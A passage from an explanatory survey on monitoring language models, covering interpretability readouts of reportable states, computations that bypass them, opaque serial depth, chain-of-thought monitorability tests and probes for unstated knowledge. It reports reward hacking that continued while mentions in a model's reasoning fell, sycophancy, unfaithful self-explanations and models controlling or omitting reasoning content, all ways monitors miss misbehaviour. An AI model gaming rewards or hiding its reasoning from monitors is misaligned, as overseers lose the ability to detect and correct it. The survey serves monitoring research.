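Other researchers have since rebuilt or used the method. *JLence*, a software project, reimplements it for four small models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. In its author's checks, the Jacobians matched direct measurements of the effects of small changes to within about 1–2%. This supports the calculation but not the idea that the J-space is a workspace. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) uses the lens on Qwen3-32B to interpret the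 direction that separates the model's normal assistant character from characters it plays. In 26 of 31 languages, the J-lens vector that best matched this direction was the one for "recommendations" or "policies". That is a sensible reading for an assistant, but the study wasn't designed to test the lens.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines the averaging step with experiments showing that the Jacobians are large for only a small proportion of position pairs. Some of these pairs link a token to itself, while others involve a few tokens that affect, or respond to, many positions. The paper treats the remaining pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out of the average. If that gives clearer readouts, some of what the present lens fails to show may be due to the averaging rather than the model.

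An informal experiment suggests that a concept can affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its report, so a monitor that reads only reportable states could miss it. In a forum post, Viswanath split vectors for concepts such as "secrecy" and "democracy" into their J-space and non-J-space parts and inserted each part separately. The model reported the J-space part immediately but denied noticing the other. A natural-language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into free text, still detected the unreported concept, which was also steering the model's behaviour. Such tools can invent content absent from the activations, so their output needs checking. An artificially inserted vector also may not behave like one the model produced itself.

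## Line breaks and language recognition: computations that bypass reportable states

Information can guide a model without appearing in its reportable states, even when researchers haven't inserted it artificially. To continue a passage, Claude has to match its language, tense and line width. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested whether Claude does this through the J-space, the small part of its activations that approximates its reportable states. Claude mostly matched these properties without the J-space, but relied on it when asked about them. Processing that works without passing through reportable states is automatic computation.

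### Changing the language in the J-space

The researchers chose eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They gave Claude four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. At the question's tokens, they swapped the J-lens vector for the true language with the vector for another language.

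After a swap from Spanish to French, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello, and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. Across the eight passages, these kinds of answers matched the swapped-in language on essentially every trial. But when Claude continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text.

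People can show a similar split between report and action. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, cite evidence that visual illusions change what people say they see but not necessarily how they move. Someone may say that one disc looks larger than another but still open their fingers to the right width when reaching for it. After the swap, Claude likewise named the wrong language but kept writing in the right one.

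The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks, so its presence did not indicate whether Claude was using it.

The experiment does not show where the information for the continuation came from. The swap changed only the question tokens, so Claude could still attend to the passage, where every representation of Spanish was intact, including the one in the J-space. The result therefore shows only that the continuation did not depend on the J-space at the question. To show that it did not depend on the J-space at all, the researchers would have had to make the swap throughout the passage as well.

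The test with the inserted sentence also may not rule out that Claude detected a change of language from the J-space alone. A swap exchanges the amounts of two vectors, so if "Spanish" and "French" were both present at the question tokens before the swap, both would still have been present afterwards.

### Counting characters without showing a number

Emails, code comments and digitised books often have a line break after a fixed number of characters. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where the next break falls. It receives tokens, not characters, so it has to keep track of how long the tokens are. If earlier lines run to about 46 characters, the current one already has 42 and the next word has eight letters, the word won't fit and the next token should be a line break. According to Dehaene and Naccache, earlier research showed that language models keep such counts.

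Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eleven short passages of several lines each and three separate tasks: continue the passage with line breaks in the right places, say how many characters a line had, and give only the first letter of that number. Claude did all three correctly on nearly every trial.

For one passage, Claude continued the text and broke the line at about the right column, but the readout showed no numbers at any position in the prompt. When asked for the count, it answered 46, and numbers appeared among the top three words at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude didn't have to write a number.

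The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, this time at every position. Claude's count changed to 65, close to the expected 66, and its letter changed to "S", but the line break stayed where it was. The table compares these results with those for language.

| What Claude had to do | Information in the readout | Output followed the swap |
|---|---|---|
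| Name the language | Yes | Yes |
| Answer a question that depends on the language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue in the same language | Yes | Mostly not |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | Mostly not |
| State the number of characters | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |
| Break lines in the right place | Almost never | No |

The failed swap is weak evidence by itself. If neither 46 nor 66 is in the J-space, exchanging them changes almost nothing, whatever Claude uses to place the break. The absence of numbers from the readout is better evidence, because the same lens readily showed numbers when Claude had to answer with a count. The lens can therefore detect counts, at least in the form Claude uses to answer questions. The experiment doesn't identify the representation Claude used to place the line breaks. It shows only that this representation did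 not appear in the readout as a number.

### Readable information and the information that drives behaviour

These experiments reveal two different problems for a monitor. In the language experiment, the monitor could read the right information, but Claude did not seem to need that copy of it to continue the text. This would normally be harmless, since a monitor that reads "Spanish" can correctly predict that Claude will write Spanish. But the prediction works only while the readable copy matches whatever drives the writing. After the swap they no longer matched, and a monitor reading the question tokens would have wrongly predicted French.

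In the line-break experiment, information about line length guided Claude's behaviour but did not appear in the reportable states that the monitor reads, so the monitor would not have detected that Claude was tracking length.

In the hypothetical invoice-approval model, the word "genuine" might appear among the reportable states while a practised routine approves the payment because it recognises the supplier's name. The monitor would then read a reason that had no effect on the decision. An auditor could discover this by swapping "genuine" for "fake" and seeing that the payment still went through. If the routine put no word in the J-space, the auditor would have nothing to swap and would need a probe trained to find the relevant information elsewhere in the activations.

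Gurnee and colleagues built probes of this kind for four properties: programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. They removed each probe's J-space component so that the probe measured only the rest of the activation, then tested 24 texts for each property. When a text had the property, the probe's reading rose by three to six standard deviations. A past-tense sentence raised the tense reading by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens list.

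The researchers also told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. Instructions like this typically raised the name of the imagined property in the J-space by several standard deviations, but left the probe's reading within about one standard deviation of normal. The J-space can therefore contain the name of a property that a text lacks and omit the name of one that it has. The probes show that information about the real property was present elsewhere, but not that Claude used it, since a probe can pick up information that has no effect on the output.

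### Questions that change what the model loads

In several experiments, including the tense experiment described earlier, Claude read the same passage after one of two questions. One asked for the next word, which required Claude to respect some property of the text, and the other asked it to name that property. Because the passage was identical, any difference in the readout at the passage's tokens had to come from the question.

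One passage called for an adjective next. When Claude only had to continue the passage, it supplied "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the top ten words at any token. When it had to name the part of speech, such words appeared at three tokens. The same pattern held for British and American spelling, level of formality, singular and plural, and tone. For example, Claude continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" whether or not it had to name the dialect. In every case the next word fitted the property, so Claude had the information in both tasks.

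Unlike Sperling's tone, the questions about tense and part of speech came before the passage, much like telling a viewer to read only the top row before showing the card. Someone could ask about a hundred properties, one at a time, and find all of them in the J-space, even though a monitor watching Claude read the same passage without a question would find hardly any. Such a result would show that Claude can load these properties when it knows what to look for, but not that it loads them without being asked.

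In the language experiment, the question must have come after the passage, because the question tokens could carry the passage's language only if Claude had already read the passage. This order is closer to Sperling's design. "Spanish" also appeared about equally often whichever task Claude had, which suggests that its appearance did not depend on Claude being asked about the language.

In the line-break experiment, it is less clear whether the question came before or after the text. Claude could have kept a reportable count as it read if the question came first, but if the question came last, the numbers must have appeared only once Claude reached it. Either way, asking for a count brought the number into the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache describe this as the same information moving from an automatic to an accessible form on demand.

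Even a late question may lead the model to put information into reportable form for the first time, much as Phillips suggests that Sperling's tone may have helped determine which letters people experienced. This matters more for a monitor than it did for Sperling's estimate, because someone testing a monitor wants to know what the monitor could have read before the question was asked.

If Claude gives the right count but no number appears in the readout from before the question, the monitor would have missed the count. These experiments wouldn't give a total like Sperling's nine letters, because he chose rows at random from a complete card, while Gurnee and colleagues chose a few properties for which they expected a clear contrast.

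### Removing the J-space from fourteen tasks

To test a wider range of abilities, the researchers also removed much of the J-space at once. At each token position, they zeroed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left out vectors for any of the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply prevent Claude from saying its answer. They made the ablation light, medium or heavy by changing the range of layers it covered.

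Heavy ablation reduced accuracy to near zero on the two-step questions, which Claude normally answers almost perfectly. Ablation disturbed next-token prediction on ordinary documents much less at most positions. The researchers then tested fourteen tasks, comparing the ablated Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its normal performance and with the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5.

| Effect of ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
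|---|---|
| Little or none, even when heavy | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Scores fell well below those of intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, open trivia questions, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets |
| Depended on how Claude answered | School mathematics problems, which held up much better with written steps than with a direct answer |

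The researchers explain the mathematics result by noting that Claude has to hold intermediate results in its activations when it answers directly. When it writes them down, it can read them from the text later, so it depends less on the J-space. This fits the results, though writing also gives Claude more passes through its layers, and each written step is easier than the whole problem. When Claude writes out its steps, monitors might find less of the calculation in the J-space but would find more of it in the text.

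Anthropic sums up these experiments by saying that without its J-space Claude "still interacted normally" but lost its higher-order abilities. It also says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. But without it, Claude did badly on trivia questions, where it had to produce the answer itself, though it could still answer multiple-choice exam questions, many of which test facts. After ablation, Claude may still be able to recognise a fact among several options but not recall it. Some trivia questions may also require more than one step.

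Part of this contrast could come from the ablation method, which spared only likely next tokens. When Claude translates a sentence or writes a sonnet, it may hold words in the J-space that it plans to use several tokens later, and ablation would remove them. When Claude answers a multiple-choice question, the option letters are probably among the most likely next tokens, so ablation would spare them. Ablation might therefore hurt writing tasks more than multiple-choice tasks, even if both involved the same amount of reasoning.

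The tasks that survived may also depend on reportable states more than their scores suggest, because the researchers removed only ten of the 25 or so J-lens vectors in a typical activation, and the lens misses some concepts altogether.

Ordinary text prediction isn't entirely automatic either. Ablation changed some predictions that required Claude to work out something about the context, such as the subject of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Claude's continuations stayed fluent but became more generic. When the researchers later asked Claude to describe its experiences, they ablated only the first third of the middle layers, because removing more vectors or ablating later layers tended to make its replies less coherent. "Interacted normally" therefore fairly describes only the milder ablations.

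Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever process the context calls for, but not when a fixed routine is enough. They also say that one could define automatic computations as those that don't need the J-space. Automatic computations would then bypass the J-space by definition, which doesn't help anyone predict which computations will bypass it. The researchers accept that they can't predict this for an arbitrary task, so they also can't say in advance whether a practised kind of misbehaviour would be automatic.

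### How Claude adds and how it says it adds

A model's account of its own method can be wrong even when its answer is right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model estimates the size of the sum and, in parallel, works out its last digit, then combines the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

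Gurnee and colleagues later applied the J-lens to some of the arithmetic features from that study. One feature is active when a sum ends in 95. The lens showed that the feature responds to numbers ending in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are close to 95, and that it makes answers ending in 95 more likely. This fits the account that the model combines two separate estimates.

The model probably learned the school method from text in which people explain arithmetic, and learned its own method by predicting the answers to sums. This training doesn't require the explanation to match the calculation. Dehaene and Naccache compare such mismatches with choice blindness, in which people given something they didn't choose may fail to notice and then explain why they chose it. Claude's self-reports can be accurate, since it could usually name an implanted concept, but naming a concept is a different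 task from describing the steps that produced an answer.

In a longer calculation, the results were readable but some of the steps were not. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and built an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal components influenced which others. The intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space in that order, followed by the answer, 49. When the researchers replaced 21 with 63, Claude's top answer became 133 (63 × 2 + 7). When they replaced 42 with 63 instead, it became 70 (63 + 7). Claude was therefore using each intermediate result in the next step.

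The multiplication was partly visible too. The graph contained "doubled" but not the number 2, and swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70. But swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect, so the researchers concluded that Claude did the first addition outside the J-space.

These swaps covered only the upper half of the layers, so Claude may have read the two numbers before the swaps could affect them. As with the number words in the earlier swaps, the lens may have missed how Claude represents 4 and 17. Even so, in the graph, most of the influence on the answer passed through the unnamed remainder of the activations. A monitor reading the J-space could detect that Claude had reached 21 and follow much of the calculation from there, but it could not show how Claude had added 4 and 17.

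## Monitors that read a model's written reasoning

When a model writes out its steps, anyone can read some of its calculation without a lens or access to its activations. Writing the steps also helps the model calculate, since Claude's mathematics scores fell much less under ablation when it could write them down. How much a monitor can learn from this text depends on how much the model has to write and whether it mentions what influenced its decision.

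### Why long calculations need text

Within a single pass, information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back to an earlier layer. A result from the last layer can reach the first only if the model outputs a token and reads it back. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses this fact to define how long a calculation a model can do between one readable token and the next.

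Length here means the number of steps that must happen one after another. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but only ten rounds if enough processors add them in pairs. A model can do this kind of parallel work well in one pass. Other problems probably can't be shortened this way. Planning when each action affects what happens next is one of them, under widely believed conjectures.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the model as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, and its depth is that of the shallowest:

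depth(*f*) = minimum, over circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path through *C*

A model's opaque serial depth is the greatest circuit depth between any two points that a person can read, which in an ordinary model are its tokens. The definition excludes enormous circuits, because a circuit that simply listed the answer to every possible input would be very shallow.

They illustrate the counting with a tiny network that takes one number, passes it through two layers of four units and outputs one number. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight (one operation) and sets a negative result to zero (one). Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time (one), adds the products in pairs over two rounds (two) and sets a negative result to zero (one). The output takes one multiplication and two rounds of addition (three). The total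 is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 operations in sequence.

The same method gives upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Most operations in sequence between tokens |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

A longer prompt hardly changes these bounds. For the 27B model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* operations, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling *T* adds only 20 operations. But each token the model writes allows another full pass that builds on the previous one.

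The bounds count elementary operations, and one useful inference may take a great many of them, so a safety team can't use the bounds to determine whether a particular plan would fit into one pass. They are more useful for comparing designs. If a model carries information from token to token through a recurrent network, its opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If it feeds its final activations back in without turning them into words, its whole chain of thought may become opaque. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version of the measure that developers could calculate before training. Across models with downloadable weights, this version mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

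Models need written reasoning for some tasks but not others. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that no training method can compress the reasoning for a truly serial task into a few tokens. Extra tokens without content don't help, because they let the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. On other tasks, erasing the reasoning doesn't hurt performance.

The depth argument doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand what a model has to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging this by testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and by considering what training rewarded. Training on human writing favours text that people can follow, whereas training on difficult problems rewards whatever text helps to solve them. They think training on human writing still has the stronger influence, but that this could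 change if developers greatly expand training on difficult problems.

### How much current models can do without writing

To measure what a model can do without written steps, testers often limit the length of its answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) allows 2,048 tokens when the model may reason in writing and at most 256 when it may not. The shorter limit doesn't confine the model to one pass, because each token of the answer takes its own pass. This matters little if the answer is a single number, but a 256-token computer program gives the model much more room to work things out as it writes.

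The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published measurements on 2 December 2026. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

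Written reasoning has therefore become optional for many more problems. The result doesn't show that Astra does 40 minutes' worth of sequential thought in its activations, because a student may spend most of that time trying one approach after another, while a model might recognise the right approach at once or explore several in parallel.

Part of the improvement probably comes from better general training. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps if their initial training made them better at predicting text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this relationship. So a model can do more without writing even if its opaque depth stays the same, presumably by using that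 depth more efficiently.

Astra's depth may also have increased. Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning, and draganover cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, a model that sends activations through the same layers more than once before it outputs a token. Each loop adds sequential steps that leave no text. If the report is right, the slow growth that Sheffield and colleagues found in downloadable models would be a poor guide to Astra.

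*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak and colleagues, had already warned that the chance to read models' reasoning, though valuable, might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers said in September 2026 that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote both the position paper and the study by Wang and colleagues, which concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

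### Testing whether the text mentions an influence

Researchers can add an influence to a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In a hint experiment, they ask a question with and without a hint towards a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when it gets the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and the written reasoning should mention the hint.

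Some switches happen by chance, so the calculation has to exclude them. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions and, when asked again without a hint, switches to a certain answer on 50 of them. With a hint towards that answer, it switches on 250, so the hint caused about 200 switches. If the reasoning mentions the hint as a reason in 100 of those, it reveals about half of the hint's influence. Dividing by all 250 switches would give 40%, which is too low.

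OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) includes tests of this kind, called intervention tests, which it says were inspired by work such as that of Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025). Its full set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments also includes two kinds of test for cases where nobody has added a hint. In a process test, experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems a proof could use, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the researchers measure a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats its grader, and the monitor has to predict it from the reasoning or actions.

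OpenAI's score is called g-mean². The g-mean is usually the geometric mean of two rates, the share of cases with a property that the monitor flags and the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly leaves alone. Squaring it gives their product:

g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of other cases not flagged)

A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and correctly passes 80% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common the property is, which makes different tests easier to compare but can hide how many false alarms a monitor raises when the property is rare. If one decision in 10,000 is harmful, the first monitor will raise about 2,000 false alarms for every harmful decision.

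OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) reports that most of the leading reasoning models it tested were fairly easy to monitor, but not perfectly. In almost every setting, a monitor did much better when it could read the model's written reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and answers. Giving the monitor more time to reason also helped more when it could read that reasoning. The paper also reports that its tests can detect simple models that researchers deliberately trained to have obscure reasoning. OpenAI later released most of the test sets and the code for the monitorability score, so other developers can check their own models.

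These are strong results for the models of 2025, which included GPT-5 Thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking. We can't apply them to Astra, because it can do much more without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also warns that models might recognise the tests or behave differently in real use.

### Necessary and optional reasoning

The depth argument applies to individual steps, so a model may have to write out most of a task and still leave out the decision that matters. Suppose the invoice-approval model has to reconcile a long contract with dozens of deliveries and price changes. If the calculation is long enough, the model will have to write down intermediate results. But it might classify the supplier as trustworthy through a single association within one pass, and that could lead it to approve the payment without the association appearing in the text. A monitor could follow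 the arithmetic and still miss the reason for the approval. It would be harder for the model to plan a fraud that needed many dependent steps without writing some of them down.

OpenAI groups its tests by method and type of behaviour, not by whether the model needed to write out its reasoning, so the tests don't directly compare necessary with optional reasoning. Process tests on hard mathematics and physics problems are more likely to require written steps. A hint can make written reasoning unnecessary, because the model can adopt the suggested answer.

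A task called Scruples tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy, which means changing an answer to please the user. OpenAI reports very low monitorability on it. The depth argument predicts this, since agreeing with someone takes no long calculation. But this is only one task, and sycophancy may be hard to recognise for other reasons. In the experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier, a monitor did distinguish answers changed by an authority's hint from those that stayed the same. Models sometimes write about influences they could have left out, but their architecture doesn't require them to.

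Monitoring tends to improve when a model writes more than it needs to. OpenAI found that its models were easier to monitor the longer they reasoned. It also compared a family of models whose initial training differed a hundredfold in computing power. A small model that reasoned at length could often nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each size of model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend.

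Another way to get more text is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint in a meaningful way. In preliminary tests, this improved monitoring, particularly when the model's original reasoning was brief. The improvement was smaller when the monitor had only the follow-up answer without the earlier reasoning, and OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming with the user. Because the question comes afterwards, some of what the answer reveals may not have been available to read when the model made its decision.

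Written reasoning can also have gaps even when the model needs it to do the task. *Ceiling of a Task* shows that a checker that does little serial work can verify a chain only if each step follows from the earlier ones by a short calculation. If the model skips a part that takes long serial work, the checker has to redo that part to verify it. The theorem is about checking whether steps are correct, but a monitor looking for a harmful aim might need much less, because a single sentence could reveal it.

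### When shortcuts continued but mentions fell

The number of times a model mentions a behaviour is the number of times it occurs multiplied by the share of occurrences it mentions:

mentions = occurrences × share mentioned

If a model's written reasoning mentions reward hacking less often, that is good news only if the model still mentions the same share of its hacks. Reward hacking means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) documents a case in which that share changed. A penalty for reward hacking was meant to apply to a model's solutions but accidentally also applied to its written reasoning. The model came from a small training run that did not contribute to Argon or any other released product.

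Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results.

| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that hacking became more common, although someone counting mentions would have concluded that the penalty had removed more than half of it. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model didn't discuss rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did discuss fell only from about 89 to 80. Mentions of related terms fell much further, perhaps because the model also wrote less about each hack.

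Training might have made the model write less about hacking even without the penalty. Google checked this with a comparable run in which the grading process had no access to the written reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall. The evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model. The count of silent hacks also depends on recognising them in the solutions, so it would miss any that left no sign in the solutions.

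Even if a developer never penalises written reasoning, a new model that mentions cheating less often than its predecessor may be cheating less, or it may be cheating as often and mentioning it less. The developer needs evidence from outside the text to tell the difference, such as the solutions in Google's case. Likewise, the invoice company would have to check the payments themselves before concluding that fewer mentions of fraud meant fewer bad approvals.

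### How far developers can rely on the text

A model's written reasoning is better evidence if the model has little control over what it contains. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested this control in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* by giving models problems with restrictions on their writing, such as reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the restrictions only 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. OpenAI tracks this ability because a model that could change its reasoning whenever it detected a monitor would make safety test results look better than they should.

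Reasoning models vary in how much they can control their written reasoning. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had much more control, which nobody knew when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content on request, although they struggle to keep this up when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI measured this only under explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use.

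Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, makes the problem worse. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found that models had less control over their reasoning after more reinforcement learning. In a 2025 study of two large training runs, OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability. Wang and colleagues, who also studied newer methods, found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards, so developers have to measure it for each model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's summary of its own tests, reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

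Training might also reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids the direct pressure that distorted Google's small run. It improved monitoring in all three test models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative. It also improved the detection of unsafe answers in models with undamaged reasoning. But text can predict an output without giving its cause. If the invoice model writes "this payment is fine" before every approval, its reasoning predicts the decision perfectly but doesn't explain why the model approved the payment.

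OpenAI no longer relies on one kind of evidence. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for its internal agents that starts with probes on their activations. The next layers are a model that reviews what the agents do, an agent that investigates suspicious cases, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The probes could catch some decisions that leave no trace in the text, and readouts of reportable states might catch others.

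OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only what somebody noticed. In a simulated attack, the testers know what the monitor should have found, as Sperling knew which letters were on his cards, but they have to guess what a real failure would look like.

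## Facts a model holds but does not state

Testers can sometimes know what a monitor should find without staging a failure. They can ask a model factual questions whose answers are in a database, then check whether its activations pick out the right answer when its output does not. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models this way and found that their activations consistently identified right answers better than their outputs did. Later work disputes how much of that advantage comes from information the model itself uses.

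### Knowledge as ranking

One answer is weak evidence of what a model knows, because the answer can change with the wording of the question or the random choice of tokens. Gekhman and colleagues therefore scored many candidate answers to each question. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a right answer scored higher than a wrong one:

*K* = pairs ranked correctly ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

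Random scores would give a *K* of about 0.5. A *K* of 1, which the researchers call perfect knowledge of the fact, means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

Three of their scores use only the model's outputs: the probability that it would write a candidate answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth comes from a probe, which reads the model's activation after the model has processed the question and the candidate answer. If the probe's average *K* is higher than that of every output score by a statistically significant margin, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

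The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, small models with downloadable weights, on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, whose answers are hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the database's answer to the list if the model had never written it. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model could answer, pairing its right answer with a wrong one. A probe trained on questions the model couldn't answer might have learned to recognise unfamiliar topics instead of correct answers.

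One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores for six candidates were as follows.

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
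| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and *K* is the share ranked correctly. Gemma's probability of writing each answer ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so *K* is 3/8. When Gemma judges each answer, *K* is 5/8, with a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" not counted as correct. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. But its highest score is below 0.5, so a monitor that accepted only answers the probe rated more likely right than wrong would have accepted none.

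The probe had the highest average *K* for every model and every kind of question. It beat the best output score by an average of 40% in relative terms (a rise from 0.5 to 0.7, for example). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so how much is left unstated varies by model. Asking the model to judge an answer was always the best of the three output methods, so a monitor can recover part of what is missing by asking a different question.

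### Right answers the model never writes

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never wrote the database's answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. That figure fell to 7.2% when the model's probability of writing the answer also had to be below 1%. Although the probe was trained on right answers that the model preferred, it can't merely have learned to favour likely answers, because the model almost never gave these ones.

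Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2%, for the model's ordinary answer, to 23.7%. Adding the database's answer to the list raised accuracy to 32.0%, because the probe could recognise some correct answers that were not among the 1,000.

The 40% gap doesn't measure how much a monitor would miss while the model gives its ordinary answer. A model stores facts in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and only some of those facts affect its activations at any moment. When Gemma answers "BMW", its activations may contain nothing about Volvo Buses. Processing the words "Volvo Buses" could bring the stored fact into the activations for the first time, much as an auditor's question might make the invoice model examine an invoice properly.

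### Recall in stronger models

Larger models store more facts but still fail to produce many of them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares 13 models and estimates that leading ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the facts tested. They fail to recall 26–34% of the facts without written reasoning and 11–12% with it. Recall depends on how popular a fact is and on the direction of the question. For example, a model might name a singer's record label but fail to name the singer when given the label and other details. Outsiders can't read GPT-5's activations, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found using a probe.

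*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways written reasoning helps a model. The extra tokens give it more computation, whatever they contain, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to recall. If the model invents some of those facts, a wrong answer becomes more likely. A model that reasons at length may therefore write down some of what a short answer leaves out, and an ordinary monitor can read it.

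### Information present and information used

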